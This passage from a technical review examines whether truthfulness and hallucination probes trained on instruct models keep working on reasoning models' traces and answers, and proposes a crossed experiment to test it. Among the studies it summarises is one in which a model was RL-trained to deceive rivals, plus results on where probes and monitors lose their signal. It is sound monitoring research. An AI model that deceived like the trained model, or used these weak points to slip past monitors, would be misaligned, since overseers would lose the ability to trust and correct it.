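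### Using an older probe on a trace

No published experiment appears to have run a frozen truthfulness probe trained on an instruct model on a reasoning model's traces. Nearly all the probes described here were trained on reasoning traces, mostly from mathematics or multiple-choice tests. Their results show that hidden states inside a trace contain usable information, but not that a probe trained on an instruct model would detect it.

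Lie-detection studies tend to avoid the problem. One detector in *Did you lie?* (2026) is a probe trained on true and false facts, but it averages only the tokens outside the reasoning. The researchers also retrained their other trainable detectors for every model. The fixed probe in *Drop the Act* comes closer to addressing the problem, but it reads the base model's hidden states instead of the reasoning model's.

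Even a chat format can make a truth probe less reliable. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe trained on plain factual statements can perform poorly in chats. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a similar probe separated true from false statements in a chat format almost as well as a probe trained on that format, but its scores had shifted, so the original cutoff might no longer work. A thinking trace differs from plain statements more than a chat format does, because it adds doubts, repetitions and competing claims.

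The probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) may be the best candidates for a first test. They score individual tokens and were trained to detect invented names and similar details in long answers. Even simple linear probes reached AUROCs above 0.85 on this task. The probes also worked on mathematical reasoning, which their training didn't cover, though the models tested were not reasoning models.

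A direct test would need labels for individual claims. A researcher could collect sentences about people from a reasoning model's traces, fact-check each one, and run the older probe at the end of every claim. She would first run the original model on the sentences alone, then on the full traces, and finally run the reasoning model on the same traces. The surrounding text would be the cause if the probe got worse at the second step, and the change in the model's weights would be the cause if it got worse only at the third.

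## Reading a probe in the final answer

When a reasoning model writes its final answer, the answer is usually already in its trace. At the end of the trace about Elena Marsh, the model inferred that she was born in Leeds, and it then answered "Leeds". It could have recalled the city a second time or attended to the earlier sentence and copied the name. An instruct model that answers immediately has no earlier sentence to copy from. If a truthfulness probe is trained on that model's answers, its training data therefore contains only names that the model recalled, worked out or guessed while answering.

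Copying could hide an invented fact from the probe. Cheang and colleagues found that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, so a guess may be detectable when the model first makes it in the trace. Once an invented name is in the text, though, the model can copy it with confidence, and the hidden state may look much the same as it would for a true name. Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis by comparing a truthfulness probe's scores for copied and recalled names in a reasoning model, but several experiments bear on whether models copy and on how detectors perform after a trace.

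### How much answers depend on the trace

Models sometimes use what they have written and sometimes ignore it. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked models to multiply two-digit numbers by writing two partial products and adding them. For 39 × 44, these are 156 and 1,560, which add up to 1,716. They then changed one partial product by up to 9 and let the model continue. If 156 becomes 159, a model that adds the written numbers answers 1,719, while a model that already has the result answers 1,716. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-8B followed the altered number in 66 percent of problems and Qwen3-14B in 46 percent.

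A second experiment is closer to questions about people. For example, the models had to name the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse, which required identifying the spouse first. Hong and colleagues replaced the hidden state for the intermediate person or thing with one from an unrelated question, which changed the output for about 61 percent of a selected group of questions. Many answers therefore depended on the intermediate step, although swapping a hidden state can also disrupt a model in other ways.

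The type of model seems to matter too. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that on commonsense and analytical problems, distilled reasoning models relied heavily on their written reasoning, while instruct models and other reasoning models often used it to justify an answer they had already reached. If this also holds for factual questions, copying will be more common in the small distilled models that most probe researchers use than in models that were themselves trained with reinforcement learning. That would fit Boppana and colleagues' finding that a probe could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer to a recall question from the start of the trace. But a model that settles on an answer early can still copy it at the end.

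### A probe moved from direct answers to answers after thinking

Hong and colleagues also ran the closest direct test of an old probe on final answers. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and added a misleading hint such as "I think the answer is (A) but I'm curious to hear what you think." With thinking off, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the letter the model chose to predict whether the hint had changed its answer. They then applied the probe with thinking on.

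They scored it by macro-F1. For each of the two classes,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Macro-F1 is the average over the two classes.

| Model and mode | Probe trained on | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Answers without thinking | 0.920 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Answers without thinking | 0.775 |
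| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Answers after thinking | 0.894 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Its own answers after thinking | 0.858 |

The first three rows use the same model weights, so the drop from 0.920 to 0.775 comes from the trace, not from further training rotating the direction. A frozen probe on a reasoning model's answers would face both problems. Qwen3-8B is a distilled model, so the test provides no evidence about reinforcement learning.

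Part of the drop may come from F1 itself, which usually falls when one class becomes rarer, even if the probe is just as good. Thinking made the model more resistant to hints, which by the probes' estimates drove 13.8 percent of the direct answers and only 7.5 percent of the answers after thinking. Suppose a probe detects 86 percent of hint-driven answers and raises false alarms on 2 percent of the rest. Its macro-F1 would be 0.92 at the 13.8 percent rate and 0.90 at the 7.5 percent rate. A probe that caught every hint-driven answer but raised more false alarms could also start at 0.92, and it would fall to about 0.87. Most of the drop to 0.775 is therefore a real loss in the probe's performance, and retraining may have recovered nearly all of that loss.

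The old probe still had some signal, since its macro-F1 was above the roughly 0.48 that a classifier would get by never flagging anything. Macro-F1 also depends on the cutoff, and the probe's outputs may have shifted while their ranking stayed largely intact, as in the Datalog models. An AUROC for the old probe would show whether this happened. Retraining also moved the best layer from 16 to 22.

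The probe detects reliance on a hint rather than falsehood. All the hints in this test were wrong, so every answer the probe should flag was false. But when Qwen3-8B saw a hint and thought before answering, it chose the right option 82 percent of the time and the hinted one 10 percent. The other 8 percent or so of answers were wrong or missing for other reasons, and the probe should not flag them. It may also miss ordinary hallucinations, such as an invented birthplace, because they usually occur without a hint.

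The experiment also gives a reason to monitor final answers. When a hint had driven Qwen3-8B's answer, the full output, including the trace, acknowledged the hint in 91 to 93 percent of cases, but the final answer alone did so in only 24 to 41 percent. A user who sees only the answer therefore usually cannot tell from the wording that the hint influenced it. About half of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's outputs contained no answer letter, even with a limit of 8,192 tokens, so a probe at that position could not be applied to them.

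### Detectors without training

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, creates a similar situation in ordinary instruct models. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested how this prompting affects eight hallucination detectors, using three instruct models and R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its thinking switched off. The researchers left out trained probes, which they considered poor at generalising, so the results are only indirect evidence about probes.

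With reasoning, the AUROC fell in 440 of 768 comparisons (57 percent), somewhat more than the roughly half expected if the choice of prompt had only random effects. The pattern is clearer when the results are separated by detector. Each detector in the table had 96 comparisons, covering two sets of trivia questions, a hallucination test and news summaries.

| Detector | What it uses | Comparisons in which AUROC fell |
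|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Probabilities of the words | 64 |
| Sharpness | Word probabilities, adjusted by hidden states | 68 |
| Hidden Score | Spread of hidden states within one response | 53 |
| EigenScore | Spread of hidden states across 15 responses | 48 |
| Attention Score | Attention within one response | 41 |

Methods based on output probabilities got worse about two times in three, while methods based on hidden states or attention got worse about half the time. Asking the model to check its own sentences did as badly as Sharpness, with 68 declines. In one example, a model named the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first. Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0 when it reasoned before answering and mentioned "reliable sources".

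The hidden-state scores had less room to fall, however, because they started closer to chance. On TriviaQA, with answers graded by matching the text, reasoning lowered the AUROC of perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.756 to 0.699 and that of the Hidden Score from 0.594 to 0.572. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, perplexity fell from 0.542 to 0.514 and the Hidden Score stayed at 0.536, so both were close to chance with or without reasoning. The effect of reasoning also depended on the grading. When Cheng and colleagues graded the distilled model's answers by similarity of meaning instead, reasoning raised the AUROC of perplexity from 0.516 to 0.659.

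The Hidden Score is also a very different tool from a probe. It is

(2/m) Σ log σ_i,

where the m values σ_i are the singular values of the matrix that holds the response's hidden states. They measure how widely the states spread, without regard to which directions they spread in. A trained probe does depend on direction, so it could work where the Hidden Score fails.

In a separate experiment on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, step-by-step reasoning made models more certain of their answers. It raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy from 55 to 77 percent and reduced the entropy of its choice, a measure of its uncertainty between the options, by 87 percent. The AUROC of a detector based on the option probabilities fell from 0.718 to 0.642. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, entropy fell by 54 percent and the AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.761. Cheng and colleagues limited the reasoning to 512 tokens,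 which probably cut off many of the distilled model's traces.

A detector's AUROC can fall when reasoning corrects the errors that were easiest to detect, even if the remaining errors are no harder to detect than before. Suppose half of a model's errors are hesitant guesses, which the detector ranks below right answers 95 percent of the time, and half are confident mistakes, which it ranks below them 55 percent of the time. The AUROC is 0.75. If reasoning then corrects all the hesitant guesses and leaves the confident mistakes unchanged, the AUROC falls to 0.55, although the detector gives every remaining error the same score as before. To distinguish this from a case where reasoning does make errors harder to detect, a researcher would have to compare scores on questions that the model gets wrong both with and without reasoning.

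### When the answer is certain either way

A study of models that answer questions about images found the sharpest loss of uncertainty in final answers. Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, compared Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 1,000 questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. For each token, he computed the entropy

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all the tokens the model could have written next and p is the probability of each. He then averaged it over the answer and tested whether it separated false "yes" answers from true ones. The AUROC was 0.899 for the Instruct model and 0.492, which is chance, for the Thinking model.

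A question about Elena Marsh's birthplace shows how a trace could cause this. Without a trace, a model might give Leeds a probability of 0.5, York 0.3 and Hull 0.2, for an entropy of 1.03. After a trace that concludes the answer is Leeds, the probabilities might be 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, for an entropy of 0.11. The entropy would be just as low if the trace had wrongly concluded the answer was York, because the final answer no longer reflects the uncertainty in the reasoning.

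Entropy over the trace did better. On Singal's two main tests, it scored 0.647 on the photograph questions and 0.764 on HallusionBench, which includes illusions and charts. The combined figure, 0.786, is higher than either, probably because entropy also helps to tell the two tests apart. HallusionBench supplied 129 of the 163 false "yes" answers, and its traces were about three to four times as long. The fair comparison with 0.492 is therefore 0.647.

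Even that comparison is uncertain, because the Thinking model gave only 34 false "yes" answers to the photograph questions, so each AUROC could easily be off by 0.1. The model also failed to reach a clear answer on 22 percent of the questions, often after a long trace. It was probably least sure about these, so the remaining answers had less uncertainty for entropy to detect. The collapse also isn't universal, since answer entropy still reached 0.716 and trace entropy 0.759 for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a model from another developer.

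Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the next token, while a probe uses a hidden state of thousands of numbers, many of which barely affect that token. The entropy result should carry over to a probe that mostly detects how certain the model is of its next token, since that certainty no longer separates right from wrong answers, but it may not carry over to a probe that detects something else.

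### Hidden states keep more than word probabilities

Tests on text models support this distinction. In *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the last token of reasoning models' final answers, with the trace still in context. On TriviaQA, the probe for Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.530 for perplexity on the same answers. The hidden states clearly still contained information about whether the answers were right. Probes that read only the question reached about 0.76 on trivia with the same model, though the questions and methods differed.

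However, when the researchers ran the same answers through Qwen3-8B with and without the trace, probes at some layers did worse with it. The researchers suggest that a probe can respond to the style of a trace, which varies a lot between runs, instead of whether the answer is valid.

Their remedy, answer-agreement representation shaping (ARS), rests on the idea that false answers are less stable. It works in four steps:

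1. The model writes a trace and an answer. The researchers save the hidden state u at the end of the answer.
2. They return to the last token of the trace, add a small random vector to its hidden state and let the model answer again. They do this six times per question.
3. The model judges whether each new answer agrees in meaning with the original.
4. They train a matrix G that turns every hidden state u into a shorter vector z = Gu, so that agreeing answers end up close together and disagreeing ones far apart.

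The loss for one question is

L = −sim(z, z⁺)/τ + log Σ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ),

where sim is the cosine between two vectors, z⁺ comes from an agreeing answer, and the sum runs over z⁺ and all the disagreeing answers. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to small differences. With τ = 0.1, a cosine of 0.9 for the agreeing answer and 0.8 for a single disagreeing one, the loss is 0.31. If training lowers the second cosine to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.007. None of this requires knowing which answers are true. A researcher then trains an ordinary probe on z, which does require labels, or uses a method that needs none. The detector reads a single answer when in use, so it doesn't have to sample more.

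The table gives AUROCs for perplexity, for a probe on the plain hidden states and for the same kind of probe after shaping.

| Model | Questions | Perplexity | Plain probe | Shaped probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.597 | 0.787 | 0.837 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.530 | 0.866 | 0.916 |
| | GSM8K | 0.608 | 0.779 | 0.899 |
| | MATH-500 | 0.516 | 0.670 | 0.782 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.566 | 0.694 | 0.770 |
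| | TriviaQA | 0.486 | 0.488 | 0.875 |
| | GSM8K | 0.585 | 0.726 | 0.776 |
| | MATH-500 | 0.410 | 0.689 | 0.800 |

Shaping improved the probe in all eight cases, usually by 5 to 12 points. The 39-point gain for the distilled model on TriviaQA is hard to trust because the plain probe probably failed for some technical reason. It did no better than guessing despite having over 7,000 training questions, while another trained detector reached 0.857 on the same test.

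Shaping can't add information to the hidden state, because it only multiplies the state by a matrix. If the first layer of the probe multiplies z by a matrix A, then

Az = A(Gu) = (AG)u,

so a probe on the plain state could in principle have learned the same function. The gain shows that a probe trained in the usual way can miss a good solution, perhaps because it fits accidents of the training data. A disappointing result from a plain probe on a reasoning model's answers is therefore weak evidence that the signal has gone.

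The method is sensitive to its settings. On TruthfulQA, the shaped probe scored 0.837 with τ = 0.5, but with four of the five other values tested it scored between 0.730 and 0.754, below the plain probe's 0.787. The test set had only about 204 questions, but the gain was similar on a different random split, from 0.764 to 0.837. A matrix trained on GSM8K's mathematics problems also worked on TriviaQA, but its AUROC of 0.878 was only about one point above the plain probe's.

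Qwen3-32B was trained with reinforcement learning. On TruthfulQA, a plain probe trained on its final answers reached 0.698, and shaping raised this to 0.779. So a truthfulness probe can work on such a model's final answers if it is trained on them. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a probe trained on an older model.

ARS would be weakest if the model copied its answer from the trace. A copied name should stay the same after a small disturbance whether it is true or false, so the instability that ARS relies on would disappear. In two published examples, noise well above the usual strength made Qwen3-8B switch partly or wholly to Chinese, but the model still gave the same fact. One of these facts was Barack Obama's country of birth, which the model could just as easily have recalled, so the examples are consistent with both copying and recall.

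### Flagging names, dates and citations

The probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* are best suited to questions about people, because they flag the individual details a model invents. The researchers asked models for long answers to thousands of prompts, including biographical questions about famous people, requests for citations and questions about court cases. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then marked every name, date, place and reference in the answers and searched the web for support.

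The probe gives each token i a probability p_i of belonging to an invented detail. In the phrase "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, so it would be misleading to train the probe to flag every token equally. The researchers used a loss with two parts:

L = (1 − ω) Σ_i w_i BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i).

BCE is the logistic regression loss, y is 1 for an invented detail and 0 otherwise, and w_i gives tokens inside a marked detail ten times the weight of others. The first sum covers single tokens. The second covers whole details and uses only the highest-scoring token in each, so one high score is enough to flag an invented date, but every token in a true date must score low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, shifting the emphasis from the first sum to the second.

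On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a linear probe detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.87. A method that samples several answers and compares their meanings reached 0.71. Adding small trainable adapters to the model raised the probe's score to 0.90 but also changed the model slightly. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short trivia answers, but probes trained on short answers did worse on long ones. This matters for reasoning models because their final answers can range from a city name to a full biography.

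The labels are noisy. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84 percent of 50 details. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81 percent of them but also rejected 16 percent of the details left unchanged. At those rates, if one detail in five were false, only about 56 percent of the details labelled as invented would be false. The researchers also counted a detail as invented when Claude found too little information to decide, so the true birthplace of someone with few traces online could easily get the wrong label.

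All five models in the study are instruct models: two Llama models and one each from the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The researchers report that a probe trained on one model can detect invented details in text that another model wrote. To do this, they run the text through the probe's own model and apply the probe to that model's hidden states. They don't apply the probe to the other model's hidden states, and often couldn't, because models such as the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llamas have hidden states of different lengths. The result therefore doesn't show that a frozen probe would work on the hidden states of a reasoning model.

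A practical way to check final answers could be to have Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its probe read only the final answer of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, without the trace. The name would then appear for the first time, as in the probe's training data, with no earlier mention to copy. However, like the fixed probe in *Drop the Act*, this probe might flag a true fact that only the reasoning model could recall.

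If a developer wants to read the reasoning model's own hidden states instead, the probe could score every mention of the name that ends up in the answer, starting with its first appearance in the trace. For Elena Marsh, it would score each "Leeds" and ignore "York", which the model had dropped. Comparing these scores would also directly test the hypothesis that copying hides a guess from the probe. If it does, the warning should be strongest at the first mention and fade by the final answer.

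## Telling real transfer from an artefact

A frozen probe can score well on a reasoning model without detecting whether claims are true. False claims may be longer than true ones, contain more hedges or come from a different dataset. A probe that learned such a feature on the original model will keep ranking claims correctly as long as the feature still distinguishes false claims from true ones, regardless of how reasoning training changes the representation of truth. In 2026, several researchers measured how much of a probe's score these features can explain and found that it ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on the dataset.

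### How much the wording gives away

A researcher can find out what the wording reveals by training a classifier that sees only the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls its score the floor. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the share of the gap that a probe covers is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg computed accuracy floors for the statements that Marks and Tegmark used to find their truth direction, using classifiers that count words, word pairs and short strings of letters. On most of the datasets, these classifiers did little better than guessing. Their accuracy was 46 percent on statements about which country a city is in, and 53 percent on statements about companies. But on two datasets that compare numbers, it was 97 and 99 percent. A statement that ends in "is larger than fifty-four" is more likely to be true than one that ends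 in "is larger than ninety-six", so a classifier can do well without comparing the two numbers. A probe trained and tested on such statements could use the same shortcut.

Such shortcuts should fail on a different kind of statement. Garg therefore trained text classifiers on one dataset, tested them on another and compared the results with those of Marks and Tegmark's published probes for two Llama 2 models. The table gives the percentage of statements each classifier or probe classified correctly, where guessing gives 50.

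| Trained on | Tested on | Text only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller numbers | Spanish–English translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 50 | 96 | 99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| Larger numbers | Smaller numbers | 0 | 7 | 55 |

The translation results are the best evidence against the idea that truth probes only detect wording. Accuracy was 0.97, which covers 94 percent of the gap between the floor of 0.49 and the ceiling of 1. The statements about numbers and translations share almost no vocabulary, so something closer to truth must have carried over. Transfer from "larger" to "smaller" was poor because the cue learned on "larger" predicts the wrong answer on "smaller". The text classifier got every statement wrong, and the 13-billion-parameter model's probe got nearly every one wrong.

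A person's name can also hint at their period and perhaps their country, so a text classifier for questions about people needs the names as input. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to predict dates for historical figures from Llama 2's hidden states. Garg found that the spelling of the name alone explained 60 percent of the variation in the dates, compared with 79 to 83 percent for the probes.

A lower score on new data doesn't always mean a worse probe. In one of Garg's experiments with small transformers, the share of variation that a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data revealed less about the answer. The probe closed 78 percent of the gap to the ceiling before the change and 82 percent after. If a frozen probe does worse on a reasoning model's claims, those claims may just be harder to judge, in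 which case a probe trained on them would also do worse.

### Datasets that reveal their labels

Some hallucination benchmarks contain a much stronger shortcut. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. In four of them, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. On HaluEval, one of the four, a score based only on the similarity of the answers' wording reached an AUROC of 0.98. The paper's own probe reached 0.96 there on Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. If a frozen probe still scored 0.96 on HaluEval after reasoning training, that would be very weak evidence of real transfer.

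On HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu classify as freely written answers, their probe and a version of Azaria and Mitchell's both scored about 0.91. Hussain and Kantarcioglu give two scores for the baseline that uses only wording, 0.77 in their results table and about 0.50 in a figure, so the probes' lead over it could be about 0.14 or 0.41.

Azaria and Mitchell's probe was also trained separately on Llama-3.3-70B and on R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made from it. On HaluBench, the AUROC was 0.911 for the original model and 0.865 for the distilled one. On TruthfulQA, it was 0.751 and 0.729. A probe trained on the distilled model was therefore only slightly worse than one trained on the original. Nobody applied the original model's probe to the distilled model, although this would have needed no new data.

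Labels can also coincide with the source of the examples. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-14B on 750 problems from three benchmarks, with thinking off. Each benchmark represented one kind of reasoning, and a probe identified the kind with 100 percent accuracy. The researchers then removed everything in the hidden states that the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length could linearly predict. Accuracy fell to 33.5 percent, which is chance level.

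The experiment by Sahoo and colleagues can't show whether the probe detected the kind of reasoning or only the format, though they conclude that it detected only format. Each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the benchmark also removed the label, whatever the probe had learned. A hallucination study would have the same flaw if it took its true statements from an encyclopedia and its false ones from a model's traces.

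*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that even when a model writes all the answers itself, ten simple features of the answer text can match or beat probes on hidden states at predicting correctness. It also found that crude rules for labelling answers as correct created a signal that was still present on other data. If the same rule is used to label the answers of both the original model and the reasoning model, a probe can learn the rule's mistakes on the first and repeat them on the second.

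The same study includes one task whose wording doesn't hint at the answer. The model judges whether a proposed final position is correct for an ant moving around a grid, and a text-only control does no better than chance. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for a score from the model's output. On paths too long for the model to follow silently, the figures were 0.58 and 0.54. So probes can detect more than the output reveals, but the advantage is much smaller than scores on popular benchmarks suggest.

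### Directions that depend on the dataset and the prompt

Wording and format may also explain why probes trained on different datasets point in different directions. Lee and colleagues compared difference-in-means directions from TruthfulQA and two collections of dialogues. The average cosine between directions was about 0.12 (83 degrees). Random directions would have a cosine of about 0.013, so the datasets have a little in common. If the hidden states in each class were spread equally in all directions, a difference-in-means probe with an AUROC of 0.834 on its own dataset would score only about 0.55 on another. With 500 labelled examples from the new dataset, probes on Mistral-7B reached an average of 0.70, far below the 0.93 they reached when trained and tested on one dataset.

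Lee and colleagues argue that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. As evidence, they split TruthfulQA into two halves by question category and found a cosine of 0.85 between their directions. But the halves also share a format, answer style and labelling rules, so we would expect the same result if the directions reflected these shared features rather than the kind of hallucination. A better test would put the same kind of error, such as a wrong birthplace, into two different formats.

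A small pilot in their study is more relevant to reasoning models. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe direction derived from supplied true and false answers to TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.477, about chance, on answers the model wrote itself. The directions for supplied and self-written answers had a cosine similarity of −0.095. The probe therefore failed before any reasoning training. If a probe trained on supplied statements fails on a reasoning model's answers, researchers need to check whether it worked on the original model's own answers before they blame reinforcement learning.

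The prompt can also change the direction. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", with and without the question "Is the following correct?" in front. For simple facts, the truth directions with and without the question were almost at right angles. Different wordings of the instruction gave closely aligned directions, so the direction depended mainly on whether the prompt asked for a judgement.

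Asking the model for a judgement sometimes improved transfer. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred poorly to simple facts without this request, but the average AUROC was 0.96 when it was included. Transfer also depended on the layer. A probe trained on plain statements about cities worked on negated statements in the middle layers, but in layers 4 to 10 it ranked them almost perfectly backwards, as if its score depended only on whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not".

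Poulis and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, but a thinking trace often contains the model's own requests for a judgement, such as "is that right?" These requests might move the direction in the same way as a user's instruction. Comparisons of an original model with a reasoning model should therefore use identical prompts.

Training on varied examples can overcome some of these limits, as Ying and colleagues showed with a single probe for every type of truth. Their narrower probes also transferred well among five of the types, but a probe trained on what they call expectation-inverted lying scored only about 0.28 on those five.

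### When a probe has two possible meanings

A probe can also learn something other than truth from clean text if the two always agree in its training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. "The bit is 1" and "the correct move is to answer 1" are the same label on ally trials but opposite labels on rival trials, so on rival trials a probe with an AUROC of *a* for the bit has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the correct move.

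Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B until it deceived every rival. A probe trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit on rival trials, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000. The bit was therefore still easy to read, although the first figure alone might suggest that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. However, the task is very simple, and the probe may have found a stored copy of the bit, since the prompt states it.

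Jayabahu cites Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who found that the average AUROC of deception probes outside their training domain fell to 0.376 across four models after RLVR that never trained against the probe, with large differences between the models. Jayabahu didn't reanalyse those models, but an AUROC below 0.5 means the probe still ranks examples by something related to the label, so it can't prove that the information has gone.

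A model's own probe can mislead in the same way. Jayabahu tried 14 system prompts on Llama-3.1-8B without changing its weights. Each prompt's own probe was trained on ally trials, and on rival trials these probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while one frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On the prompt where the own probe scored lowest, the frozen probe scored 0.986, although both had perfect AUROCs on ally trials. An own probe is therefore a reliable upper bound only if its training data separates truth from the labels that usually accompany it.

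For questions about people, the most obvious correlate of a correct answer is the person's fame. A probe that detects only fame, like one that detects only hard problems, could do well on a whole test but no better than guessing among equally famous people.

### Letting another model read the text

Garg's text classifiers use no world knowledge, so they are a weak baseline. A second language model that reads the text is a much stronger one. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) gave a source passage, a question and a finished response to such a model, which they call an observer. They averaged its hidden states over the response at a middle layer and trained a logistic regression on the result to predict whether any part of the response was unsupported by the passage. *A Single Direction of Truth* had introduced an observer probe in 2025.

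Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probe on 15,090 RAGTruth responses written by six language models. The AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 across four observer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The same probe worked on responses from all six models, including GPT-4, whose hidden states are not public. On GPT-4's responses, the largest observer's probe reached 0.811. Leaving one model's responses out of the training data changed the results by about 0.02 at most.

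Response length explained only a little of the probes' performance. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664, but when Rathmayr and colleagues compared responses of similar length, the best probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881. Asking the observers whether the response contained anything unsupported gave AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728, so their hidden states contained information that their answers didn't, at least with the one prompt the researchers tried.

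Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe every method as close to chance on RAGTruth, although their table lists one at 0.78. They used only 500 responses. Rathmayr and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80 even with 5,000, so the near-chance scores are probably due to too little training data rather than missing information.

If a probe on a second model reading the same text (an observer) detects hallucinations as well as a probe on the model that wrote it, the writer's probe may not be using information found only in the writer's hidden states. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't make this comparison, but others have. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, probes on a different model were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of probes on the writer. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) tested whether probes could find where a hallucination starts, and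 the writer had no advantage. On a measure that combines precision and recall, a small observer scored 0.242 and the larger writer scored 0.221, both of which are low.

These results don't rule out that a model writing about people has private information about whether its claims are correct. In RAGTruth, the observer can check a claim against the passage. When a model writes that an obscure painter was born in Leeds, an observer can spot an error only if it knows the painter or if the sentence sounds like a guess. The writer's hidden states might also reflect whether it recalled the city or made it up. We can test for this only with people whom the observer doesn't know. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) applies a similar idea to questions. It uses one model's hidden states, which can contain only public information about the question, to predict whether another model will answer correctly.

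### A crossed experiment

The new experiment proposed below would combine these controls to test a truthfulness probe on a reasoning model. It would use one model family, such as Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters, and vary four things separately.

| What varies | Options |
|---|---|
| Weights that compute the hidden states | Base, supervised fine-tuned, instruct, RL-trained |
| Text before the claim | Question only, instruct model's answer, RL-trained model's trace |
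| Probe | Frozen probe from an earlier model, own probe, text classifier |
| Labels | Claim true or false, question answered correctly without thinking, question answered correctly after thinking |

Only a probe trained on the last checkpoint before RLVR can isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Probes trained on the base and instruct models test whether an existing probe still works in practice.

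The questions would ask for facts such as people's birthplaces and birth years, with the people grouped into five bands by Wikipedia page views. The RL-trained model would answer each question several times, and a fact-checker would label the claims. Each band needs about 200 true and 200 false claims for a standard error of about 0.02 at an AUROC of 0.85. Invented names would form an extra group. All specific claims about them are false, so this group can measure how many errors the probe catches but not its AUROC.

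Calculating the AUROC within each fame band prevents differences in fame from inflating the probe's score. Comparing a true and a false answer to the same question is a stricter test. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows why both comparisons matter. Hidden states from early in the reasoning added little predictive information beyond question difficulty across different questions, but they still helped to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

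To separate the effect of new text from the effect of new weights, the researcher applies the base model's probe in four situations, using the same standard sentence for the claim each time, such as "The painter was born in Leeds". The AUROCs here are invented.

| | Claim after the question | Claim after the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's weights | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| RL-trained model's weights | 0.84 | 0.71 |

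With the base model's weights, adding the trace lowers the score by 0.12. Changing to the RL-trained weights lowers it by another 0.03 when the trace is present and 0.02 when it isn't. Most of the drop would then come from the text, so turning the direction back would not help much. If the bottom-right figure were 0.55 instead, the new weights would lower the score substantially only when the trace is present. A test on short statements, like those Du and colleagues used, would not detect that.

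The researcher chooses the probe's layer using only the base model, as in *Honesty Is a Race*, and loads every model at the same numerical precision. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally used different precisions for training and applying their probes, the probes lost 0.02 to 0.16 AUROC, which is enough to be mistaken for an effect of reinforcement learning.

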